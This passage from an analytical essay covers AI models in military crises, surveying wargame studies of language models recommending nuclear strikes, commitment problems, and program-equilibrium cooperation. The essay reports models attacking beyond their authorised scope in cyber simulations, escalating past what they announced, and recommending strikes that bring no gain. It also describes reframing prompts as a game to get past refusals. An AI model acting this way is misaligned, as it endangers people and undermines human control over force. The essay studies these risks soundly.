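Threats worked poorly for similar reasons. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after any nuclear move, including a warning. A government weighing millions of deaths might have been more cautious, but in the game these deaths carried no penalty beyond the loss of military strength and territory.

### Striking an opponent that cannot hit back

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario where fear could not explain a nuclear strike, because the opponent had no nuclear weapons. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Alpha had armed its nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game at once by eliminating Beta, which could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

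In one version Alpha was losing badly, in another the two sides were evenly matched, and in the third Alpha was so far ahead that it would win anyway. Touchent asked each model 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often five of the models recommended a launch, with the English figure first and the Japanese second.

| | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
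| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

In the last column, Alpha gains nothing it needs from a launch, yet GPT-5.2 recommended one every time in English, as did models from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. By this measure, these models look predatory or worse, since even a predatory state attacks only when it has something to gain.

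But the test may also measure how literally a model takes its instructions. In one answer, GPT-5.2 correctly pointed out that the rules set no penalty for a launch. Touchent also presented the test as a board game, because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. This framing removed those refusals, which are also a form of restraint.

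Still, the people who give a military system its objectives also forget to mention things. If B tells its system to make sure that A cannot interfere with an operation, and says nothing about the command network, a system that takes the order literally could attack the network without hostile intent. Models can fill such gaps very differently, as Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 did.

### How much the wording matters

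The same experiment shows how easily a model's restraint can change. When Touchent instructed Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, its launch rate in the winning scenario rose from 40 to 93 percent. When told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched 37 percent of the time. With both the prompt and the reasoning in Japanese, the rate was 7 percent.

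The Japanese answers mentioned moral costs and civilian lives much more often, although the prompt mentioned neither. Even in English, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 answers that used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent suggests that the experience of being bombed gave Japanese writing about nuclear weapons different associations, which is plausible but unproven. Reasoning in another language is not a reliable safeguard, since Gemini Pro's launch rate in the winning scenario rose from 53 percent in English to 100 percent in French and Portuguese.

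These results cast doubt on the assumption in Schelling's model that each side knows P, the chance that the other attacks although it should not. If the limit on P were 50 percent, one added sentence would move Claude Sonnet from well below the limit to far above it. A might know which model B uses and still be unable to estimate P, because B's instructions are secret. B might not know P either, if it tested the model with one set of instructions and deployed it with another.

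### The same question asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this instability on a larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country had to decide and added different framing sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

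The models were much more restrained than in Payne's or Touchent's tests. They recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It almost always launched in Touchent's game. In Payne's game, it reached the level of nuclear use in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Payne counts whole games and the others count answers, but the pattern suggests that the model's choices depend heavily on what the task rewards. The benchmark had no winner and no score, Payne's game rewarded the more forceful side, and Touchent's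 offered certain victory with no downside.

Even within the benchmark, the answers were unstable. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts produced 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, so much of its apparent aggression was inconsistency. But consistent models were not necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

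Which country a model advised affected its recommendations more than how the scenario was framed. Models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect real doctrine, since some states do threaten early nuclear use and the models often cited a country's actual policies. A country's reputation could also become self-fulfilling, because if B is known for favouring pre-emption, a model trained on text about B might recommend pre-emption to it even if B's present leaders would rather wait. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. They raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

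The benchmark also included questions about whether states should cooperate with agreements to limit nuclear weapons, which is closer to the question A and B face. GLM and Gemini rejected cooperation in about 70 percent of their answers, while ERNIE and GPT favored it in more than half. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. So a model that rarely recommends an attack may still be a poor partner in a restraint rule.

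But the choice between cooperating and refusing was probably too crude. When the researchers let the models reject both options and propose something else, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed some form of conditional cooperation. That is encouraging for a rule that each side keeps only if the other does, although the sample is tiny and the models did not have to carry out their proposals.

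Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and used only English prompts. Their models also chose just once, so they could not respond to an opponent. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model recommends at the start of a crisis than of what it would do after several rounds of provocation.

### Newer models and lesser forms of pressure

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in a dispute over Greenland. The models could escalate through military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or leaving the alliance, so the study provides no direct evidence about first strikes. Kimi was the most escalatory model and Claude the least, though Claude still escalated in about 19 percent of rounds. In one comparison, wording meant to prime the models for coercion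 raised Gemini's score from 0.082 to 0.162, but Claude's only from 0.061 to 0.077.

Claude's low ranking contrasts with Payne's results, in which Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of nuclear use more often than either of the other two models. The model versions and the games both differ, so it is unclear whether this is progress. A cannot judge B's system by which company made it, or rely on last year's tests if B has since installed a newer version.

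### Whether models keep to their own limits

A restraint rule needs a system that stays within a limit even when crossing it would give it an advantage. Claude did something like this in Payne's study. It repeatedly threatened to destroy cities but never chose all-out nuclear war, whether it was winning or losing, though nobody had told it to stop there. GPT-5.2 also stopped short of deliberately attacking cities, even under a deadline. So models can keep to limits under pressure, but these limits were the models' own and allowed far more escalation than most governments would want.

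The models' announcements were a less reliable guide. At low levels of force, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 percent of the time. When it chose between nuclear options or major steps towards them, it usually did more than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in their record of past turns but failed to adjust. If B's system behaved this way, A would see it keep its word in dozens of minor incidents and might conclude that it would also keep its word about the command network.

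Neither Payne nor Touchent gave the models an explicit restraint rule, so their results do not show how well a model follows one. Cyber operations provide more direct evidence. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a new model had attacked targets outside its authorised scope in a sizeable share of simulated operations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that if two states signed an agreement and then relied on their own models, neither could currently tell whether a model would ignore its orders and attack.

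### From a chat model to a military system

AI Frontiers argues that studies like Payne's describe a situation that will not arise, because no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgment. The technical obstacles are also serious, since an enemy could manipulate the data such a system relies on. This argument is persuasive for nuclear launch, and Payne himself says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But Jensen and colleagues point out that models can still shape the assessments and options that decision-makers see. If a model lists a nuclear threat among the reasonable responses in one crisis out of five, leaders may come to see it as a normal step.

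The argument is weaker for A and B, whose systems already choose when and how to attack in cyberspace and with drones. Unlike the models in these tests, those systems would have narrower tasks, military data, access to tools and probably additional training, all of which could make them more or less restrained. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each complete system in the form an organisation will use. B could test its own system this way, but A could test B's system only if B gave it access.

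The published results may also be too reassuring about A and B because they involve nuclear weapons. Models learn from a lot of writing that treats nuclear war as a catastrophe, which may be why they so rarely recommended it in the benchmark. Writing about cyberattacks contains no comparable taboo. A model that would never recommend a nuclear strike might treat disabling a command network as a moderate, even humane, alternative because it causes no immediate deaths.

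The opposing systems have not practised against each other either. AI Frontiers predicts that military AI systems from rival states will first meet in a real crisis, because no government will reveal its best system in advance. A can simulate B's behaviour with its own model, but the experiments suggest that a different model, or the same model with different instructions, could behave quite differently.

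## Keeping limits after fighting has begun

Suppose that A and B are now fighting. B's system has shot down some of A's drones and A's system has hit back, but neither has attacked the other's command network. Keeping such a limit after fighting has begun is called *intrawar restraint*. Both sides could still lose far more than they have, so both may want the limit to last. But they have to agree on where it lies without a treaty and possibly without talking.

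Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that enemies can agree on limits without speaking to each other, a process he called tacit bargaining. Each side looks for a line that it thinks the other will also expect it to choose.

### Why some lines are easier to keep

In one of the puzzles Schelling gave to players, two commanders each want as much of a map as they can get but would rather not fight. Each must tell its troops where to stop without consulting the other, and the troops will clash if the two lines overlap or leave a gap. Roughly two thirds of the players stopped at a river that crossed the map. The 15 who did not drew 14 different lines, so almost any two of them would have fought. A commander who thought the river gave the other side too much still did better to accept it, because no other line was equally obvious to both.

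Too much information can hide an obvious answer. Schelling asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a tax of $25 without talking. Twelve out of 16 chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead.

He concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, and "no gas" left them nothing to interpret. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which they could hardly have settled without negotiating. In the Korean War, the United States used no atomic weapons, which was a clearer limit than using only small ones. It also sent equipment but no troops to help the French in Indochina. A state shows where it means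 to stop by sending no troops, because once it has sent 5,000 it could always send more.

Such limits also draw strength from the risk that, if one side breaks them, the two sides will not find new ones in time to stop the war from growing. Schelling thought a losing side might therefore accept a limited defeat rather than break the limits.

By this reasoning, "do not attack the command network" is a better rule for A and B than "disable no more than a tenth of its links". But the edge of a network is harder to identify than a river. If a satellite carries both drone video and orders from headquarters, B may count it as part of A's drone force while A counts it as part of its command network. B could then attack the satellite and believe it had kept the rule.

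A could try to settle such questions in peacetime, but B may refuse to discuss them. Schelling expected the Soviet Union to refuse such talks. The United States would be more willing to use nuclear weapons against a local attack if it thought the war would stay limited, so Soviet leaders had a reason to make limits look impossible. Their refusal to talk did not prove that they would ignore limits once a war started.

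An announcement can help even if the other side rejects it. Schelling imagined two men in a plane, one of whom says that if he ever had to find somebody on the ground below, he would go to the highest hill. The other man hates climbing, but if they have to bail out, he will go to the hill because it is the only place either of them has mentioned. A could similarly announce which parts of B's network A's system will spare. This would help only if B wanted a limit when the time came, and a predatory B might move its most valuable equipment into the places A had promised to spare.

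### What American plans asked of the enemy

In June 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a conspicuous limit on nuclear war. In a speech excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech* (2011), he said that if the Soviet Union launched a major attack on NATO, the United States should aim to destroy Soviet forces, not civilians. It would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society, which would give Soviet leaders a strong reason to spare American cities.

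The line between forces and cities was a difference in kind, but it would have been much harder for the Soviet Union to keep. Soviet leaders would have had to spare American cities while American missiles destroyed the weapons that protected their own. They would have needed forces that could survive long enough to be worth holding back, which they lacked in the 1960s. They would also have had to recognise an attack on an airfield beside a city as an attack on the airfield rather than the city. McNamara's speech caused an uproar, partly because people feared that talk of limited war would make nuclear war more likely, and he soon went back to stressing the threat to destroy Soviet society.

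When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, the war plan offered him five options, all of them enormous. Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, puts the smallest option in 1971 at about 3,200 bombs and warheads. The *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, puts it at 2,500 by 1973. The plan's first task normally included destroying command centres, but the president could choose to spare those in Moscow and Beijing if he wanted to keep a line of communication open. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said it was "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people.

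In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered a wide range of smaller nuclear options. A passage quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) required each option to limit the level, scope and duration of the violence in a way that the United States could make clear and credible to the enemy. In *Nuclear Policy*, his memo recommending the decision, Kissinger told Nixon that the options had to control escalation by setting clear boundaries on the scale of an attack. The United States kept the large options in case this failed.

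James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, defended the change in public. In a report excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006), he argued that the Soviet Union could now attack military targets selectively, and that a president's threat to retaliate might not be believed if the only option was a massive attack on cities. Under what Schlesinger called intrawar deterrence, the United States would hold back the forces that could destroy Soviet cities during a war and use the threat of them to protect its own cities.

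The new options depended on Soviet leaders paying attention to how many weapons the United States had fired, as well as to what the weapons hit. Schelling's argument suggests that relying on numbers was the options' main weakness, because scale is a matter of degree. A Soviet leader who learned of 20 approaching missiles would have had to decide within minutes that they were a warning rather than the start of an attack with 2,000. In 1973 the commander of the American bomber and missile forces, General John Meyer, doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack with more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. Kissinger believed they would look for excuses not to escalate, but the director of the CIA pointed out that they could escalate through a misunderstanding.

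The CIA reported later in 1974 that the Soviet Union would probably develop ways to fight a limited nuclear war in Europe or against China, but was less likely to accept limits in a war between the Soviet and American homelands. Hines's interviews with retired Soviet officers broadly support this.

### Ball's case against control

The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that limits would probably collapse soon after a nuclear exchange began, partly for technical reasons. An all-out attack requires little more than a single order. To keep a war limited, leaders have to find out what the enemy has hit, choose a reply, order particular units to carry it out and stop if the enemy stops. This requires working headquarters, sensors and communications, which are more vulnerable than many of the weapons they control. The fighting therefore damages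 the command system when leaders most need it.

A Pentagon study that Kissinger requested in 1969 supports Ball on this point. As Burr recounts, it found that the United States could carry out a preplanned attack but that its command centres were unsuited to a limited nuclear war. Neither the Pentagon's command centre nor the backup in Maryland could survive an attack, and the airborne command post had limited capability.

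Ball's other objections were political. The two governments might have different aims and ways of making decisions, and each would be under pressure at home to hit back. The enemy also did not have to accept American rules, as Snyder had warned in 1977. *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?* (Costlow, 2023) quotes Ball's conclusion that some of these problems were so basic that it might be impossible to control a nuclear war at all. Bruce Blair, another specialist in nuclear command, thought that both superpowers would quickly lose control of their arsenals.

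Costlow replies that critics rely on fear to prevent a nuclear war but assume that fear stops working once one has begun. Ball himself thought that the danger of escalation would probably deter leaders from using even a few nuclear weapons. If so, the same danger should seem more real to them after the first explosion. Schelling argued in a 1986 interview that nobody who expected an all-out war would start with a small attack, because that would give the enemy the chance to launch a large one. A small attack is therefore evidence that the attacker wants the war to stay small.

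In *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, Colby argues that leaders would still care about what an attack had hit, how much damage it had done and what terms the enemy was offering. He accepts that escalation may sometimes be impossible to control, but thinks an arsenal usable only for a massive attack would do little to deter smaller attacks. Harold Brown, the defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, was highly sceptical that anyone could control a nuclear exchange, but thought it would be irresponsible not to try.

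Costlow lists three conditions for a limited nuclear war: both sides must believe that limits are possible, prefer them to an unlimited war, and sense that the other side may think the same. But he assumes that both sides still control their forces, which Ball doubted. The argument from fear is therefore a good answer to Ball's political objections but not to his technical one, because a frightened leader who cannot reach his missile crews cannot restrain them. Fear can also push a leader to attack if he expects to lose his missiles by waiting.

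Critics also worry that limited options make leaders more willing to start a nuclear war. Herbert Scoville, an arms control advocate, wrote in 1975 that flexibility only made it easier to pull the trigger. How much this matters depends on how well the limits work. Suppose every nuclear war would become all-out without limited options, but one in ten would stay limited with them. The options would then reduce the risk of all-out war only if they increased the chance of nuclear war by less than about 11 percent. If half of all nuclear wars would stay limited, the chance of nuclear war could double before the risk of all-out war returned to its original level. Neither side has good evidence for how many wars would stay limited or how much more likely the options would make nuclear war.

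By Ball's argument, the ban on attacking command networks is more important for A and B than most other limits, because the others depend on it.

### Britain and Germany in the Second World War

Nobody has fought a limited war with nuclear strikes on both sides' homelands, but enemies tried to keep other limits in World War II. Jeffrey Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) compares three of them: restrictions on gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Britain and Germany both professed to accept all three when they entered the war in 1939, but only the limit on gas lasted.

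| Limit | What the armed services preferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No use of gas | Neither army thought gas suited its way of fighting | Held |
| No sinking of merchant ships without warning | The German navy valued submarine attacks on trade; the British navy relied on its battleships | Germany broke it first |
| No bombing of civilians | The British air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland; the German one mainly prepared to support the army | Britain pressed harder to abandon it |

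Legro explained the results by military culture, the dominant beliefs within an armed service about how to fight. These beliefs shaped what each service trained for, what plans it could offer the government and how it interpreted the enemy's actions. A service tended to resist limits on its favoured way of fighting and to tolerate limits on other methods, even after the enemy had broken them.

The rival explanation is fear of retaliation. Both countries had gas and could have dropped it on each other's cities. In 1942 Winston Churchill publicly threatened to do so if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Fear of retaliation probably helped to preserve the limit on gas, but it does not easily explain why the other two limits failed, since both sides could also retaliate with bombs. In the spring of 1940 Germany had the stronger air force, so Britain had much to fear from an exchange of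 bombing. The British air force still wanted to attack German industry, and the government allowed it to in May.

The history of gas also shows that restraint depended heavily on circumstances. In June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas against German troops on the beaches. Members of his staff objected, as Legro's theory would predict, but Churchill liked the idea and Britain prepared to carry it out. The invasion never came, so nobody knows whether Britain would have used gas. An armed service's culture may determine which limits it wants to break, but the government's decision to allow it may depend on fear and desperation.

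Schelling's distinction between kind and degree fits the three outcomes too. Either side could tell whether the other had used gas. "No bombing of civilians" was much less clear, because factories and railway yards stood among houses and night bombers were very inaccurate. A British review in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and in September Germany began bombing London deliberately.

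Three limits and two countries are too few cases to distinguish between these explanations. But Legro's account suggests that A could check whether B has a cyber force whose main purpose is to break into command networks. Such a force would probably argue against the rule and be quick to report that A has violated it. An AI system that B has trained mainly to attack networks might have the same bias, even if nobody argued for it.

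### When machines read the signals

Tacit bargaining works because people tend to notice the same things. A language model trained on human writing might choose the river in Schelling's puzzle too. A system trained only on network traffic and the positions of drones might not distinguish a headquarters from any other building with many radio links.

Restraint is also hard for a machine to detect, because it consists of attacks that do not happen. Defensive systems are usually built to find intrusions, so if A spares B's command network for a week, B's system may report only the hundreds of attacks that A made elsewhere. It would detect the pattern only if its designers had built it to track targets that A could have attacked but did not. Even then, it might attribute the pattern to A's failure to find a way in.

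RAND researchers examined such problems in an early wargame, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players acted for the United States, China and other countries in a future confrontation in East Asia. Their forces included crewed and autonomous systems, and they could decide how much autonomy to allow. Some players showed resolve by giving their machines more autonomy. The speed of these systems then led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

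The study was exploratory and covered only a conventional conflict, and its wargame cannot show how often such escalation would happen. No real autonomous weapons took part, so the people running the game had the machines act as they thought real ones would. The study also predates today's language models, although the models in Payne's later experiment often misread each other's actions too.

The game could not settle a further problem with the players' use of autonomy as a signal. Letting a machine fire without permission makes a threat more credible only if the enemy knows about it. B can see that A has moved its ships but not that an officer has changed a setting on them. If A announces the change, B may not believe it. If B does, it has to worry about A's false alarms as well as A's intentions.

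Machines could also make some limits easier to keep. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that national security professionals playing wargames responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Similarly, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, Donald Trump called off a planned strike that he had been told might kill 150 people, because he thought it out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The first human death is a conspicuous line of the kind Schelling described. But the RAND researchers suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. This may be because an enemy that expects a mild response has less reason to avoid attacking drones.

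In these cases, people had time to decide that a lost drone mattered less than a lost pilot. James Johnson, in *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2022), argues that AI may leave less time for such decisions, while false information spreads faster than officials can correct it. His argument is theoretical. But if A's and B's systems exchange attacks every ten seconds and the two governments need ten minutes to agree on a pause, there will be 60 more attacks before it begins. Any of these could break a limit that both governments wanted to keep. Schelling had a similar worry about nuclear war. He thought that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could ruin the chances of limiting one, and he recommended deciding in advance who would send and receive messages, and through whom.

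A could set separate alarm thresholds for protecting itself and for attacking B. Similarly, its system could shoot down an approaching drone at once but take much longer to decide that B has broken the rule on command networks, because that decision could lead both sides to stop following the rule.

The extra time lets a side investigate an apparent violation before retaliating. In 1943, German bombers raided the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, which injured hundreds of people. Because the injuries followed a German attack, they looked like good evidence that Germany had started using gas, until a medical investigation traced the gas to the ship. A machine with orders to answer gas with gas might have retaliated before the investigation was finished.

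## How a party can bind itself to restraint

No court or police enforce the rule between A and B. If A promises to leave B's command network alone but later would gain from an attack, A has little reason to keep its word. B can foresee this, so the promise does little to reassure B, even if A means it today.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this a commitment problem. He imagined two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce a deal, neither can trust the other to keep it. The prospect of meeting again does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

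Fearon showed that no peaceful bargain is self-enforcing when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what they dispute. This advantage is the difference between a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if the other side does. When the advantage is that large, at least one side will want to attack under any bargain. The earlier bargaining example, in which striking first raised a side's chance of winning to 65 percent, met this condition.

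Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about that advantage, he found none who thought that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes. He also thought that two sides who both wanted peace, and feared only that the other might attack out of fear, could easily sort things out by talking. Chassang and Padró i Miquel later found that small doubts can be enough to defeat such a peace, so Fearon may have been too optimistic.

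He considered preventive motives more common and explained them as a commitment problem too. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90 percent of this one, so owning it for good is worth 10. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and B would lose 2 by fighting, whether or not it won. From next year, A's chance of winning will be 80 percent. If B fights now, it can expect 5 minus 2, or 3. If it waits, a later war would be worth 2 minus 2, or nothing, so A will be able to demand everything. Even if A lets B have the whole prize this year, B ends up with only 1, which is less than it can expect from fighting now.

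B therefore attacks, although a permanent even split would have been worth 5 to each side. A would promise such a split, but it would have no reason to honour the promise next year. B has this motive even if it does not expect A to attack. Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

### What a state can stake on its promise

AI could create this problem on a large scale if one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power from it. A rival that expected this, even wrongly, might attack while it still could. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such power to threaten their survival. They do not claim that AI will make such power possible.

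In Patell and Guest's model, A is about to become dominant and B must decide whether to attack first. Each side loses 10 in a war (the numbers here are invented). If B waits, A can exploit its dominance, and B would then lose 100. An aggressive A would gain 50 from exploiting its dominance, and a restrained A would gain nothing. B does not know which type A is. Before B decides, A can take on a cost to make its promise of restraint more believable. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost, following the political scientist Kai Quek.

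| Kind of cost | Example | When A bears it | Effect on an aggressive A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that voters and allies would punish A for breaking | Only if A breaks the promise | Holds back if the cost is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Money spent on making AI systems follow their rules | At once, whatever A does later | None |
| Installment cost | Later spending on the same work | Later, whatever A does | None |
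| Reducible cost | A deposit that A gets back if it keeps its promise | At once, with a later refund | Holds back if the deposit is at least 50 |

Sunk and installment costs fail to show that A is restrained, because an aggressive A has more to gain from B's trust. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to 10 to earn that trust, since it would lose 10 in a war. An aggressive A would accept a loss of up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain 50 from dominance. B therefore learns nothing from seeing A accept a loss.

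Tying hands and reducible costs do not reveal which type of A B faces either, since both types would accept them. But if A would lose enough by breaking its promise, even an aggressive A does better to keep it.

It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if the country benefited. Foreign governments might be unable to punish a dominant state. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*.

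Patell and Guest also describe a *type-shift problem*. A may be restrained today but aggressive by the time it is dominant, because it has new leaders or because power has changed its current ones. In the example, B should wait only if the chance of such a change is at most 10 percent, which is the cost of war divided by B's loss from being dominated. A single election could bring a larger risk. This limit applies only when the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to restrain an aggressive A, although Patell and Guest present it as a weakness of tying hands. If A would lose 60 by breaking the promise, it will keep it even after becoming aggressive, unless its new leaders value dominance at more than 60.

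### Deposits, locks and laws

Patell and Guest's most concrete idea for a deposit is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely and indefinitely, so nobody would have to decide when to return them. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant United States might retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host at the same time as its main target.

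A state could instead give up the ability to break its promise, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build weapons that can fire only after the other side has attacked. Both sides would then have a reason to fool the sensors that detect an attack, the owner to unlock its weapons and the enemy to keep them locked. A limit on location is simpler, because a missile only has to determine its own position. For A and B, the nearest equivalent might be a list of network addresses that A's system cannot attack. But B would have to supply the list, and would thereby reveal to A where B's command network is.

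Training AI systems to refuse forbidden attacks is less dependable. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove such training at little expense. A system that refuses to attack might also help build a successor that would not refuse.

Laws may not fit autonomous attacks either. A bill introduced in the American Senate in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict. It defined this as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest note that a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner. (Congress never passed the bill.)

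Another option is automatic punishment. For example, a switch could cut the power to military data centres if sensors detect that their owner has struck first. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty is harder for a powerful state to evade, but it gives the state's enemies a reason to fake the evidence.

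### From preventive war to pre-emption

Patell and Guest consider preventive war against a state about to become dominant. In the pre-emptive case, A and B can both strike tonight. Less is at stake in one attack on a command network than in permanent dominance, so a deposit of realistic size might outweigh the gain from striking. But the two sides would have to arrange the deposit before the crisis, and a software update could change a system's "type" in minutes.

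A larger difference is that both sides now have to be bound. In Schelling's payoffs, peace is worth 1, a simultaneous attack 0, and winning by surprise h, set here at 1.2. If A forfeits a deposit of 0.3 by attacking, a surprise attack is worth only 0.9 to it, so it no longer wants to attack a peaceful B. But if A expects B to attack, holding back brings −1.2 and attacking brings −0.3, so A still attacks. Like the threats considered earlier, the deposit removes A's predatory motive for attacking but not its fear of being attacked.

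A deposit of more than 1.2 would keep A from attacking even then, but it would also let B attack without being attacked by A. The agreement could let A recover the deposit if B attacked first, but someone would have to decide who attacked first.

Both sides need a *conditional commitment*, a binding rule of the form "I hold back if, and only if, you are bound to hold back". *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to an article on bargaining that Schelling published in 1956. Governments find such commitments hard to make because each has to see whether the other is bound, and because the conditions are circular. A is bound if B is, and B is bound if A is, but both conditions also hold when neither is bound.

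### Programs that read each other

A computer program, unlike a government, can let an opponent read exactly how it will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's source code before acting. He defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes his solution to the prisoner's dilemma as a program that cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

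With the same payoffs as before, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if they can't exchange programs, both should attack. Now suppose A submits Tennenholtz's program, with "hold back" for cooperate and "attack" for defect. If B submits a program that always attacks, A's program detects the difference and attacks too, so B gets 0. If B submits a copy of A's program, both hold back and B gets 1. B therefore prefers restraint, even though it would rather win than live in peace and even though the two sides meet only once.

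A's program may misread B's. If it lets a strike through with probability e, submitting a strike is worth e × h to B. Restraint still pays as long as

**e × h < 1**

With h at 1.2, this holds until A's program misses 83 percent of strikes. The program can be that unreliable because winning is worth only slightly more than peace. If h were 3, it could miss at most a third of strikes. The same condition applies to Q, the chance that a surprise attack succeeds, because reading B's program is one way to make B's surprise attacks fail.

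Programs can also make the opposite mistake and attack a restrained opponent. If each program makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, independently of the other, conditional restraint is the better choice when that rate is below about 35 percent. If the victim of a one-sided attack loses 5 instead of 1.2, the limit is about 16 percent.

### Restraint by proof

Restraint is fragile if it depends on two systems having identical source code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other attack it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two hostile states are also unlikely to run identical software.

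If A's program and B's program each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither will ever finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids this problem. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each is looking for a proof about the other, so it is not obvious that either will find one. They do, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. If a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

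1. Take the statement "both programs hold back".
2. If it had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other holds back.
3. Each program would then hold back, because that is what its code tells it to do. The statement would therefore be true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 use only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can itself prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement. Both programs find the proof and hold back.

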